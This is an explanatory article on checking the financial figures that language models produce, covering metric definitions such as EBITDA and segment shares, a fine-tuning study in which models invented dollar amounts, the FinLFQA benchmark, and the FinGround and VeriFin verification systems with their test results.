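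Agand also tested whether models can detect when a program runs correctly but uses a wrong input. Software took a correct program, replaced one input with another number from the same document, reran it and changed the answer to match. A checker passed only if it accepted the original and rejected the altered version. Llama 3.3 70B passed on 76.9% of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 84.6%, and a small model Agand trained on such alterations on 92.3%. Gemini 3 Flash passed on 15.4%, though it often gave no usable verdict. The ranking is uncertain because there were only about 13 pairs. Still, every checker missed at least one error that comparing the inputs with the right table cells would have exposed.

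## What must a model know that the cited page does not say?

A filing gives a company's figures but often not the rule for combining them. To work out Apple's operating margin from page 29 of its 10-K, a model has to get the formula from somewhere else, and citing that page doesn't show that the formula is right. Knowledge grounding addresses this by tying an answer to an explicit source for the definitions, formulas and rules it relies on. It works well for terms with one agreed definition, but many financial terms have several definitions and some have no agreed definition at all.

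### Two denominators for one segment

In one error that Guan and colleagues examined, an agent calculated Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment as 19.1% of revenue instead of 17.5%. The agent had already retrieved the correct denominator as well as the one it used, so better search wouldn't have helped.

The two percentages imply that the combined revenue of the reportable segments (the divisions whose results a company must report separately) is greater than the company's total revenue. If total company revenue is 100, the segment's revenue is 19.1, and the combined revenue of the reportable segments is 19.1 ÷ 0.175, or about 109.

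When a company's segments report more sales in total than the company itself does, it is usually because the segments sell to each other. Suppose one division sells an engine to another for $1 million, and the second builds it into a truck that it sells for $5 million. The two segments report $6 million of sales in total, but the company has received only $5 million from customers, so its consolidated accounts leave out the internal sale.

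A good argument for 17.5% is that the segments' shares then add up to 100% instead of 109%, but 19.1% isn't absurd. Someone who wants to know how much of Caterpillar's revenue from customers comes from the segment would need a third figure, the segment's sales to outsiders divided by total revenue. The question was only how significant the segment was, so the agent should at least have said which denominator it used.

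### Measures with no standard formula

US companies prepare their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), but many also publish measures of their own. One is free cash flow, which is typically cash from operations minus capital expenditure, such as spending on buildings and machines. In their guidance *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, warn that free cash flow "does not have a uniform definition" and that its title doesn't describe how it is calculated. Despite the name, a company may not be free to spend this cash, because many companies have compulsory debt payments that the measure doesn't deduct.

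Another common measure is EBITDA, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Depreciation and amortization spread the cost of long-lived assets over several years. The SEC staff do set a formula for EBITDA. "Earnings" means net income, and a measure calculated any other way needs a different title, such as "Adjusted EBITDA". A reader can tell from that title that the company made adjustments, but not which ones.

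Suppose Harrow Tools, the imaginary company with revenue of $500 million, has net income of $40 million, taxes of $12 million, interest of $10 million, and depreciation and amortization of $25 million. Its operating income was $67 million, after subtracting a restructuring charge of $8 million but before subtracting a $5 million loss on an investment. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

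| Measure | Calculation | Result | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA under the SEC staff's definition | 40 + 12 + 10 + 25 | 87 | 17.4% |
| Operating income plus depreciation and amortization | 67 + 25 | 92 | 18.4% |
| Adjusted EBITDA, excluding the restructuring charge | 87 + 8 | 95 | 19.0% |
| Adjusted EBITDA, also excluding the investment loss | 87 + 8 + 5 | 100 | 20.0% |

A model could give any of these results with correct arithmetic and a correct citation for every input. Harrow's bank could add another version, because loan agreements sometimes set conditions using their own definition of adjusted EBITDA.

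The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which sets the accounting rules for listed companies in most other countries, will soon require more disclosure. Its new standard, IFRS 18, applies to financial years starting in 2027 or later. A staff paper from the IFRS Foundation, the board's parent body, quotes the requirement that companies disclose which income and expense items their own measures include and exclude.

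According to Disclosure Hub's *Management-defined performance measures* (2026), the requirement covers only subtotals of income and expenses that convey management's view of the company's overall performance, and the board decided against including cash flow measures. It therefore excludes free cash flow and ratios such as return on equity. IFRS Community's *Identification of Management-Defined Performance Measures (MPMs)* notes that the board has tentatively decided to propose extending the requirement to some cash flow measures.

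### Where a definition can come from

A system can look for a definition in at least six places.

| Source | Strength | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Shows what the person asking wants | Most questions don't include a formula |
| The filing | Gives the company's own rule for its own measure | Another company may use the same name for something else |
| The calculation linkbase | Comes from the company in machine-readable form | Covers sums and differences, but not ratios or growth rates |
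| A curated list of metrics | Applies one rule to every company and can include ratios | Someone has to choose the formulas and keep them up to date |
| A graph of how metrics relate | Lets software follow a calculation through several steps | A wrong definition affects every metric that depends on it |
| An encyclopedia entry | Exists for almost every common term | Gives a textbook formula that the company may not use |

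The linkbase is the most reliable of these for the totals it covers. Guan and colleagues had a usable accounting relationship for 591 of 600 answers in one test, but the questions asked for subtotals from financial statements, which are the kind of total a linkbase defines. A linkbase would not contain a formula for Apple's operating margin or Caterpillar's segment share.

A curated list can include such ratios, but it needs dates as well as formulas. Property companies, for example, report funds from operations, a measure that the trade association NAREIT defines and has revised since 2000. The SEC staff accept the version in effect in May 2016 and also let companies adjust it, with conditions. A check against a single undated formula could therefore reject a correct figure from an older filing or from a company that made permitted adjustments.

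Gaps in a checker's list of formulas can also go unnoticed. FinVerify, the checker that Guan and colleagues built, compares a calculation with a list of standard formulas. If a listed formula applies but FinVerify can't verify the inputs, it abstains. If it finds no matching formula, it skips this check and can still accept the answer without checking its formula, as long as the other checks pass.

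### Following a calculation through a graph

A graph of metrics records which figures each metric depends on. Return on equity, for example, is often defined as net income divided by average shareholders' equity, which is half the sum of the opening and closing balances. Software can follow these links to the three figures in the filings and require the model to use them. This prevents the model from substituting operating income for net income or the closing balance for the average. If the opening balance is missing, the software can stop before the model guesses it.

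*Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that also stops when evidence is missing, although its graph contains reported facts rather than definitions. The system matches the companies, financial concepts and periods in a question to entries in the graph for one document. It then gives the model the connected facts, with their units, dates, page references and supporting text. If these aren't enough, it tries again with the document's whole graph, but never with facts from an unrelated document. The model's instructions are to reply "insufficient data" when the graph doesn't adequately support an answer.

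The system keeps the retrieved facts with each answer, so developers can tell whether an error came from a gap in the graph, poor retrieval, a bad calculation or the final wording. But a graph of facts wouldn't have solved the Caterpillar problem, because it could have given the agent both denominators, each with the right label and page number, without a reason to prefer one. The system also relies on the model to follow an instruction to abstain, which is a weaker safeguard than software that can't run a formula without all its inputs.

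### When definitions conflict

When a question defines its own formula, FinVerify uses that instead of the one in the standard list. In one example from Guan and colleagues, the question defines a ratio as revenue divided by the average value of property, plant and equipment over two years, while the standard list divides revenue by assets. Suppose Harrow has revenue of $500 million and total assets of $800 million, and its property, plant and equipment was worth $180 million last year and $220 million this year. The question's formula gives 500 ÷ 200 = 2.5, and the general one gives 500 ÷ 800 = 0.625. FinVerify also checks that the agent's program averaged the two years.

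When the question contains no formula, the right source depends on what the person wants to know. If someone asks for Harrow's adjusted EBITDA, the model should use the company's own definition, because Harrow created the measure. If someone asks whether Harrow is more profitable than a competitor, it's better to apply one formula to both companies, since the SEC staff warn that such measures aren't always comparable. If someone asks whether Harrow has broken a loan condition, only the definition in the loan agreement matters.

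An encyclopedia entry is a reasonable last resort for the definition of a common ratio. If two definitions are still plausible and give different results, the assistant should report both and explain the difference, which takes one sentence in Caterpillar's case.

### Training the knowledge into the model

Developers could instead try to teach a model financial knowledge by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized set of examples. Li and Liu (2026) found in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* that this can make a model invent figures.

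The researchers trained one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small and now old general model, on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. They trained a second version on the same examples plus about 500 on financial concepts and 2,000 calculations. The original and both new versions then summarized 240 passages, 80 from real 10-Ks and the rest synthetic. Half of the passages contained no absolute quantities such as amounts of money, so a model must have invented any dollar figure in its summary of one of these.

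The table gives the percentage of summaries that a program flagged for an invented amount of money.

| Passages | Original model | Trained on writing | Trained on writing, concepts and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts (80) | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| From 10-Ks, no amounts (40) | 2.5 | 90.0 | 70.0 |
| Synthetic, with amounts (80) | 0.0 | 58.8 | 95.0 |
| From 10-Ks, with amounts (40) | 35.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 |

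One passage from Nvidia's 10-K said that data centre revenue rose 142% but gave no amounts. The original model repeated the percentage. Both fine-tuned versions gave the company's revenue as $1.3 billion, with growth of 13% in one summary and 11% in the other. The second version put the figure "USD 1011 million" in half of all its summaries. The fine-tuned models seem to have learned that a financial summary contains revenue and cash flow figures, and included some whether or not the passage did.

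The first two rows are the best evidence, because the program sometimes flagged genuine figures when the passage contained amounts. Li and Liu attribute the original model's 35.0% to this fault.

They also conclude that training on calculations makes the problem worse, because the overall rate rose from 82.5% for the first version to 90.8% for the second. But the whole increase comes from the synthetic passages with amounts. The second version did no worse in the other three groups, and its rate was 20 percentage points lower on the 10-K passages without amounts. The evidence against calculation training is therefore much weaker than the evidence against this particular training on financial writing.

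Fine-tuning improved some skills. On a five-point scale scored automatically, the ratings of the version trained on writing rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for extracting risk factors, though with only ten examples of each. A version trained only on calculations got 32% of 50 problems right to within 1%, while the original model got none. The fine-tuning at Ant Group, which rewarded facts that the documents supported, also slightly reduced unsupported claims. The harm probably depends on what the training examples teach, and none of the calculation examples here demonstrated when to leave a number out.

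Li and Liu suspect that fine-tuned models in law and medicine could similarly insert standard precedents or laboratory values, but they didn't test this.

The experiment also didn't measure whether the models had learned any definitions. Even if they had, a reader couldn't look up the version a model was using, and developers would have to retrain the model whenever a definition changed. IFRS 18, for example, will substantially change how companies present their income statements. It seems safer to keep formulas in a source that people can inspect and update, and to use the model to identify which formula a question requires.

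### Where definitions run out

Some claims can't be checked against a definition. The agent that wrongly described 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations as the majority also concluded that the payment schedule "minimizes near-term liquidity pressure". Software can reject the first claim because 43.3% is less than half. The second is doubtful because the other 56.7% falls due within five years, but no accounting rule specifies what share due in that period would be too high to support the claim.

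Even accounting experts can fail to agree on a definition. Many companies report "unusual" income and expenses separately, and investors and others asked the IASB to define the term. According to the IFRS Foundation, the board proposed calling an item unusual if it's reasonable to expect nothing similar in type and amount for several years. Most respondents wanted a definition but disagreed with this one, partly because it was subjective. The board considered alternatives, found no agreement and dropped the idea.

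Under US rules, a company can't label a charge it excludes from a performance measure as "non-recurring" if a similar charge occurred in the past two years or is reasonably likely to occur in the next two. Software could search old filings for similar charges, but someone would still have to decide what counts as similar. Judging whether a charge is likely to recur requires a forecast. The rule covers only the description, so a company may still be able to exclude the charge under another label.

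Whether a company's debt is "high" is a judgment too, but whether it exceeds a loan's limit may have a definite answer. Suppose Harrow owes $270 million, and its loan agreement limits debt to three times adjusted EBITDA. If the agreement excludes the restructuring charge, adjusted EBITDA is $95 million and the ratio is 2.8, within the limit. The ratio would be 3.1 under the SEC staff's definition of EBITDA, so an assistant that used that definition would wrongly report a breach.

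The agreement still doesn't settle whether 2.8 is high for a toolmaker. That depends on how steady Harrow's sales are, when the debt falls due and how much risk the reader can accept. An assistant can cite sources for the ratio, the limit and the ratios of similar companies, but it should present "high" as a judgment and give its reasons.

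## What happens when models must show evidence, code and concepts together?

Citing a page, writing a program for the arithmetic and naming the formula each guard against a different kind of error. In *FinLFQA*, Long, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to do all three for each part of an answer. GPT-4o, the strongest overall, cited most of the right paragraphs, but fewer than a third of its programs ran and it named fewer than a fifth of the finance concepts it should have. Its figures were no more accurate when it had to provide all three with its answer than when it first answered without these requirements.

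Long and colleagues state that in finance "citation attribution alone is insufficient to mitigate hallucination", where hallucination means output with no basis in the source. The errors described in earlier sections are good reasons to agree. But FinLFQA doesn't measure how much adding code and concepts reduces hallucination.

### The task

FinLFQA has 1,008 questions, most of them comparing two companies' 10-Qs for the same quarter. Annotators with finance backgrounds wrote the questions and reference answers, and finance experts checked them. The model receives about 40 paragraphs and tables from the two reports and a list of around 20 finance concepts, so it doesn't have to search for anything. It must divide its answer into numbered clauses and attach up to three things to each:

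- the numbers of the paragraphs that support the clause
- a Python program, if the clause contains a calculated figure
- any concepts from the list that the clause relies on

One question asks how much the net cash used in investing differed between two water companies, American Water Works and California Water Service, in the first quarter of 2024. This is the main part of the reference answer:

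| Statement | Evidence | Program | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Water used $733 million and California Water used $109.8 million | Paragraph 15 of American Water's report and 17 of California Water's | None | Cash used in investing = sum of all cash outflows for capital and other investments |
| The difference is $623.2 million | The same two paragraphs | 733 − 109.8 | The same definition |

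Some of the reference material is doubtful. The definition in this example is loose, because net cash used in investing also subtracts inflows, such as proceeds from selling an asset. Another reference answer has California Water's asset management showing "approximately 182.81% of its Return on Assets", which makes no sense. Long and colleagues say they paired companies from the same industry, but one of their examples compares Zscaler, a software company, with Chevron, an oil company. A model can lose points for disagreeing with a flawed reference answer, so a low score doesn't always mean the model was wrong.

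### How the scoring works

Each kind of attribution has its own score.

**Evidence F1** compares the paragraphs the model cited with those the annotators cited. If the annotators cited four paragraphs and the model cited five, including three of those four, the model's precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 60% and its recall is 3 ÷ 4 = 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75), or about 67%. The score measures agreement with the annotators, so a model loses points for citing a different paragraph that also supports the claim.

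**Code execution rate** is the percentage of the model's programs that run, whether or not the result is right.

**Concept recall** is the percentage of the annotators' concepts that the model also named. Naming irrelevant concepts doesn't lower the score, so a model could get 100% by listing every concept it received.

Two more scores cover the answer itself. **Numerical F1** works like evidence F1 but compares all the numbers in the model's answer with those in the reference answer. A number matches if it is within 1% of the reference number, so 31.79% would match Apple's operating margin of 31.97%. Numbers can also match if they differ by a factor such as 1,000, because "3 million" and "3,000 thousand" are the same amount. Depending on how the software applies those factors, it may accept a figure that is a thousand times too large.

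Finally, GPT-4o judges the model's answer using the reports, the question and the reference answer. It gives 1 to 5 points each for accuracy, numerical correctness and support from the reports, so the total ranges from 3 to 15.

### Three ways to produce the attributions

Long and colleagues compared three procedures. In the simplest, the model writes its answer, then adds the evidence, code and concepts in a separate step. In the second, it writes everything at once. The third adds self-revision. The model writes a full response, runs its own programs, uses the results to criticise the response, and rewrites it. It repeats this until it finds nothing to improve or reaches the maximum number of rounds.

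The table gives GPT-4o's results on the 302 questions in the development set.

| Measure | Added afterwards | All at once | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence F1 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| Programs that ran | 9.3% | 26.3% | 29.8% |
| Concept recall | 19.3% | 17.3% | 17.1% |
| Numerical F1 | 42.3 | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Judge's score (out of 15) | 13.6 | 13.7 | 13.5 |

When models wrote their answer, evidence, code and concepts together, only the code changed much, and it improved. Long and colleagues think a model writes more consistent programs alongside its answer than when it has to reconstruct the calculation afterwards. But numerical F1 fell for six of the eight models and rose for two. GPT-4o's fell only from 43.4 to 41.8 on the 706 test questions, so the safest reading is that the procedure made little difference to the figures.

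GPT-4o's evidence was better than its F1 score suggests. When it added attributions after answering, it cited 78.1% of the paragraphs the annotators had listed, but only 49.0% of the paragraphs it cited were among them. A reader would usually have had the right paragraph along with some unnecessary ones.

Concept recall was low for every model, and the best score was 22.4%. Disagreement about labels may explain part of this. For a clause about growth in depreciation, the annotators chose the ratio of capital expenditure to revenue, which isn't used to calculate that growth. A model that left this ratio out would have lower recall.

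### Why the judge's scores are so much higher

GPT-4o scored 13.7 out of 15 but had a numerical F1 of about 40. Much of the gap probably comes from correct numbers that aren't in the reference answer. In one response, GPT-4o compared the current ratios (current assets divided by current liabilities) of two oil and gas companies, EOG and NOG. It gave all four balances, the ratios of 2.32 and 0.96, and the usual benchmark of 1. It calculated both ratios correctly, and Long and colleagues fault the answer only for its length.

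Suppose the reference answer gives only the two ratios. The response contains seven different numbers, excluding dates, so its precision is 2 ÷ 7 = 29%. Its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 44%. But a judge who checked the response against the reports could reasonably give it full marks for numerical correctness.

Extra numbers can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o's answers contained only 54.9% of the reference numbers when it wrote everything at once. A good answer to an open-ended question, such as what a change in interest expense indicates about a company's strategy, might use different figures from the reference. In other cases, the model presumably got the number wrong or left it out.

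The judge's scores may also be too high. GPT-4o graded its own answers and gave them 4.4 out of 5 for numerical correctness. Two people with finance backgrounds graded 50 responses, and their scores correlated at 0.85 with the judge's totals and 0.63 with its scores for support. A high correlation shows that the judge and the people ranked the answers similarly, but it would be the same if the judge scored every answer a point too high.

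Numerical F1 can also be too generous. If a model swapped the two water companies' figures, all three numbers would still match and the model would score 100%. A claim can also give the right number but the wrong direction of change. When Zhu and colleagues tested newer agents, 350 claims stated the direction of a change and passed the check on digits and arithmetic, but 20 of them got the direction wrong.

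Neither score measures the percentage of claims that are true. Newer models show a similar gap between partial and full credit. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% on 615 questions under standard scoring and 50.9% under "Complete Answer" scoring.

### What went wrong

Long and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4o's responses, 50 from each procedure, and sorted the errors they found.

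| Type of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 25% | Omitting a necessary paragraph and citing two unnecessary ones |
| Code execution | 22% | Defining a function for percentages but giving it no numbers |
| Extraction and calculation | 20% | Rounding 81.4% to 82% |
| Knowledge | 15% | Citing the formula for net profit margin for a fall in net income |
| Fluency, consistency and reasoning | 12% | Presenting an inference about two companies' strategies as a fact from their reports |
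| Other | 6% | Giving a far longer answer than necessary |

These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. Faults in the evidence, code and concepts make up 62% of the errors, and an answer can be correct despite any of them. The 12% category includes outright hallucinations, wrong dates and data from the wrong company.

In a separate review of 50 failed programs, 46% defined a function but never supplied its inputs, another 20% never returned a result, and 16% had faulty indentation. A programmer could fix the indentation in seconds, but a function without inputs is useless as a record of the calculation.

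Some of the code would have been useless even if it had run. One program was supposed to show how a bank's net interest income would respond to a rise in interest rates, but the model had typed in the answer, −3.1, instead of having the program calculate it.

### Self-revision and outside feedback

Self-revision helped only with code. When a program fails, the interpreter returns an error message, which gives the model new information. Rereading its own answer gives the model no new information, so it may repeat its original mistake.

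Long and colleagues tested whether better feedback would help by having other models criticise the answers. Llama-3.1-8B received feedback from Fino1-8B, a model of the same size and design with further training on financial data. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B received feedback from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

| Model | Feedback from | Evidence F1 | Programs that ran | Numerical F1 | Judge's score |
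|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No revision | 35.1 | 14.1% | 27.0 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Itself | 32.6 | 22.0% | 25.6 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fino1-8B | 37.2 | 24.2% | 30.9 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No revision | 15.1 | 22.5% | 19.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Itself | 10.0 | 22.5% | 18.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.3-70B | 17.0 | 19.9% | 22.9 | 8.0 |

Outside feedback raised numerical F1 by three to four points, while self-revision lowered it. Long and colleagues attribute the larger gain to Fino1's financial expertise. That is plausible, but Fino1's developers also trained it to reason better, and the experiment can't separate the effect of expertise from that of reasoning.

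The gain for Llama-3.2-3B has little practical value. Llama-3.3-70B had a numerical F1 of 36.5 when it answered the questions itself, so anyone who could run it as a critic would do better to ask it directly.

The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, didn't benefit overall from revision. Its numerical F1 was 6.6 without revision, but fell to 2.3 when it used its own feedback and to 5.1 when it used feedback from Llama-3.3-70B. These figures correct for two rows in the published comparison that seem to be mislabelled, because they repeat the main table's results for other procedures.

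*RefineBench* (2025) reports a much larger effect of outside feedback in a more general test. When models revised their work on their own, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 31.3%. With explicit feedback on what to fix, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% by the third round. The higher score is close to a best case, because in ordinary use someone has to find the mistakes first.

### Did the extra requirements make answers more accurate?

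FinLFQA doesn't show whether requiring code and concepts as well as citations reduces false claims, because every procedure in it requires all three. A proper test would give the same model the same questions twice, once asking only for citations and once also asking for code and concepts, and have experts count the false claims in each set of answers. Long and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so their statement that citations alone are insufficient is a reason for building the benchmark, not a finding from it.

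The closest comparison is between the first two procedures. In one, GPT-4o first answered without being told to provide evidence, code or concepts, then added attributions afterwards. In the other, it had to supply all three along with its answer, with the list of concepts available as it wrote. Writing everything at once produced almost the same judge's score and a slightly lower numerical F1, so there is no sign that the extra requirements improved the answers.

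This is weak evidence against computation traces in general. When the model writes everything at once, its programs don't run until the answer is finished, so they can't correct its figures. Self-revision runs the programs first, but most of GPT-4o's programs failed and produced no result.

Moving the calculation out of the model may work better. *FinNextAssist* (2026) describes a system that does calculations in separate software and retrieves data from authoritative structured sources. On the Finance Agent Benchmark, a public test of research using SEC filings, the system raised the same model's score by 20.68 points. Because it changed both the evidence and the calculation, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The test also measured accuracy rather than hallucination.

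### Tests of newer models

GPT-4o and the other models in the FinLFQA experiments are now old. Current agents can run a program, read the error message and try again, so most of the coding failures above should be much rarer. Two tests from 2026 also grade evidence and calculation separately, though neither requires a list of concepts.

*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 123 financial tasks, with access to web search and a Python interpreter. Experts wrote criteria for each task that covered finding the data, citing suitable sources, and calculating and presenting the answer. In one task, the model must work out what share of US social media advertising revenue in 2025 went to Meta's advertising business in the US and Canada. It has to find four quarterly figures in Meta's disclosures and the market total in an industry report, then calculate 85.278 ÷ 117.70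 = 72.45%. Naming the two sources earns 20 points, finding the data 50, and the calculation and final answer 30.

Claude Opus 5 met 87.6% of all criteria but met every criterion on only 69.1% of the tasks. Across the 15 models, 17.5% of correct answers lacked some of the required evidence. The rate was 8.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Correct answers that lack evidence would count as hallucinations only under a definition that also covers unsupported claims.

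All 15 models scored lower on calculation and presentation than on finding data, but these scores include calculations that failed only because of a wrong input.

*BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects. Its 928 questions require more financial judgment than those in FinLFQA. One asks whether the software company Dayforce's adjusted operating profit of $410.5 million is overstated if spending on software development counts as a real cost. Dayforce had recorded $90.1 million of that spending as an asset instead of an expense. The model has to find both figures, check that the adjusted profit doesn't already include a charge for the software, and then subtract the spending from the profit to get $320.4 million.

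The best system earned 58.8% of the available points, and every system got less than 45% of the final answers right. The authors chose questions that existing agents had failed, so these rates don't measure how often agents fail at everyday work. The models differed mainly in how often they had all the right data and definitions. Among attempts that did, calculation scores depended far more on the question than on the model.

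The model with the most accurate final answers didn't always score highest when judges graded every step. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final answers were correct 8.7 percentage points more often than Gemini 3 Flash's, but Flash scored 2.3 points higher on the step-by-step grading. A bank that needs to audit each figure could therefore prefer a different model than a bank that only compares final answers.

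## Can software check a cited figure against company filings?

Software can check many figures from a US company's financial statements very reliably, because the company files those figures in machine-readable form, along with the sums that connect them. In one test, 484 of the 485 answers a checker accepted were correct. Checkers that have only a passage and a table let through far more errors, and they also reject many correct answers.

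A checker makes a false accept when it approves a wrong claim and a false reject when it rejects a correct one. Some checkers can also abstain when the evidence is insufficient. Abstaining avoids both mistakes, but a person then has to check the claim.

### Splitting an answer into claims

FinGround, the system that Guo and colleagues built, checks answers written in ordinary prose. It searches the filings for relevant passages and tables, and keeps each table's row and column labels attached to the numbers. After a model has written an answer, FinGround takes four steps:

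1. Split the answer into atomic claims and sort them into six types.
2. Match each claim to the passage or table cell that bears on it.
3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
4. Rewrite every contradicted or unverifiable claim, with a citation to the exact paragraph or table cell.

The type of claim determines how FinGround checks it.

| Type | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
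| Numerical | "Total revenue was $42.3 billion" | Compare the number with the table cell |
| Temporal | "Revenue declined in Q3 2024" | Compare the period |
| Entity and attribute | "The CFO is Jane Smith" | Match the person to the role |
| Comparative | "Revenue grew 15% year-over-year" | Redo the comparison |
| Regulatory | "Per SEC Rule 10b-5 requirements" | Look up the rule |
| Computational | "Gross margin was 62.4%" | Find the formula and recalculate |

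To check a computational claim, FinGround picks a formula from a library of 47 templates, finds the inputs in the tables and recalculates the figure, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding. For example, it would mark a claim that Apple's operating margin was 46.9% in 2025 as contradicted, because the recalculated figure is 31.97%.

Rewriting can introduce new errors. One answer claimed that a company's operating margin had improved by 3.2 percentage points. The true figure was 1.1, but FinGround changed 3.2 to 1.2. Guo and colleagues found new errors in 4.1% of the 300 rewritten claims they evaluated.

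### How many calculation errors do general checkers miss?

Guo and colleagues report that existing detectors miss 43% of computational errors, but they base this figure on one detector, FActScore, tested on 200 computational claims. FinGround, which recalculates figures, caught all the errors in the same test. Like FinGround, FActScore splits answers into atomic claims, but it checks them all in the same way. The two systems also split answers and match evidence differently, so the test doesn't show how much of FinGround's advantage comes from recalculating.

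FinGround did less well on the full set of test answers, where its F1 for computational claims was 90.2%. On 50 claims where the number was wrong by no more than 5%, it caught only 71.4%. This is a serious weakness in finance, because last year's figure is often within 5% of this year's.

In a four-week pilot, 24 analysts at one firm put 1,847 questions to FinGround and reported 27 hallucinations that it had missed. Of these, 56% were computational claims whose inputs were outside the text FinGround had retrieved. The true number of misses could be higher, because the pilot counted only those that analysts noticed. The pilot also had no comparison group.

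The main detection test used answers from old OpenAI models. FinGround's F1 was three to four points lower on answers from Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a firm would need to retest FinGround on answers from the model it uses.

### Fewer hallucinations, but few extra right answers

On FinQA, the set of questions about earnings reports, 18.6% of GPT-4o's claims were hallucinations, meaning the evidence contradicted or didn't support them. With FinGround, the rate was 3.6%, but the share of questions answered correctly rose only from 73.4% to 75.1%.

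A system can remove a hallucination without producing the right answer. Suppose Harrow Tools has an operating margin of 13.4%, but an assistant asked for the margin makes up a figure of 16%. The system could remove the hallucination by deleting the figure, which leaves the question unanswered, or by replacing it with last year's margin and a correct citation, which still gives a wrong answer.

Guo and colleagues tested what happens when FinGround deletes failed claims instead of rewriting them. The hallucination rate was still 3.6%, but accuracy was 70.2%, lower than GPT-4o's accuracy without FinGround.

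Better search accounts for the small gain in accuracy. When GPT-4o was given FinGround's retrieved passages without its checks, its hallucination rate was 11.3% and its accuracy was 75.8%. Adding the checks cut hallucinations by about two thirds and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 75.1%.

Removing unsupported claims is still worthwhile because it keeps potentially misleading figures out of reports. But about a quarter of FinGround's answers were wrong, so the 3.6% hallucination rate is not the chance that an answer is wrong. The paper also doesn't identify which program classified the claims used to calculate that rate. If it was FinGround's own detector, part of the fall in the rate was automatic, because the system had already removed or rewritten the claims that the detector rejected.

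### Testing a figure with a solver

VeriFin, from Hall and colleagues, checks a single numerical answer and never rewrites it. It relies on XBRL facts, the tagged figures in a company's filing, and on Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold at once. VeriFin works as follows:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes the metric, period, unit, inputs and formula.
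2. Ordinary software looks for an XBRL fact that matches each input's concept, period and unit. It normally uses the filed value even if the language model read a different number.
3. The software looks for the formula in a source other than the answer. It tries the question, then the filing's calculation linkbase, then a list of standard metrics, and finally any definition in the filing's text.
4. Z3 tests whether the answer is consistent with the inputs and the formula.

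VeriFin gives no verdict if it can't establish an input or the formula. Taking the formula from somewhere other than the answer helps catch omissions, because a model that leaves an item out of its calculation will usually leave it out of its own formula too.

One of the test questions asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025, with the total hidden from the income statement. Apple spent $34,550 million on research and development and $27,601 million on selling, general and administrative costs. In millions of dollars, the conditions are:

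```
r = 34550               research and development
s = 27601               selling, general and administrative
t = r + s               total operating expenses
|t - answer| <= 0.5     the answer may differ only by rounding
```

The tolerance is half of the last unit that the filing reports. Apple reports whole millions, so it is $0.5 million.

If the answer is 62,151, all four conditions hold, because 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151. VeriFin marks the answer as verified.

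Suppose the model answers 57,467, Apple's total for fiscal 2024. The difference is 62,151 − 57,467 = 4,684, far more than 0.5, so no value of *t* can satisfy both the third and fourth conditions. VeriFin rejects the answer and lists the conditions that conflict. A program that only searched the cited page for the number would have accepted 57,467, because it appears in the next column.

For a simple calculation like this, plain subtraction would work as well as the solver. The difficult part is choosing the right inputs and formula. In one case, VeriFin checked a correct answer for fiscal 2025 against facts for fiscal 2026 and rejected it.

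The list of conflicting conditions may also help a model correct itself. When Qwen3-30B received this feedback on rejected answers, it corrected 46.3% of them on the first attempt, compared with 6.5% when it was only told to try again. Hall and colleagues used different sets of answers for the two conditions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### VeriFin's results

The main test, XBRLFiling, has 600 questions about subtotals in the 10-Ks of 28 US companies. Hall and colleagues compared VeriFin with an AI judge, a language model that reads the question, evidence and answer, then accepts or rejects the answer.

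Qwen3-30B answered about 368 of the questions correctly. The judge accepted 166 of its right answers and 87 of its wrong ones. VeriFin accepted 304 right answers and no wrong ones, so it was safer and more useful than the judge.

The table shows VeriFin's decisions on answers from three models. The 92.2% accuracy and 1.2% abstention rate in the paper's introduction match the results for Claude Haiku 4.5.

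| Answers from | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 304 | 63 | 0 | 231 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 | 46 | 0 | 92 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A more accurate model leaves fewer errors for a checker to catch. VeriFin rejected 40 of GPT-5.5's 600 answers, but 37 of those were right. Accepting all 600 unchecked would have let through only three errors. An analyst who kept finding that rejected answers were right might start to ignore the rejections.

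VeriFin also had no false accepts on two other sets of questions, FinanceBench and TAT-DQA, where GPT-5.5 made more mistakes. The AI judge accepted 9 wrong answers from GPT-5.5 on FinanceBench and 31 on TAT-DQA. But VeriFin abstained on 20 of the 67 FinanceBench questions and 80 of the 403 TAT-DQA questions.

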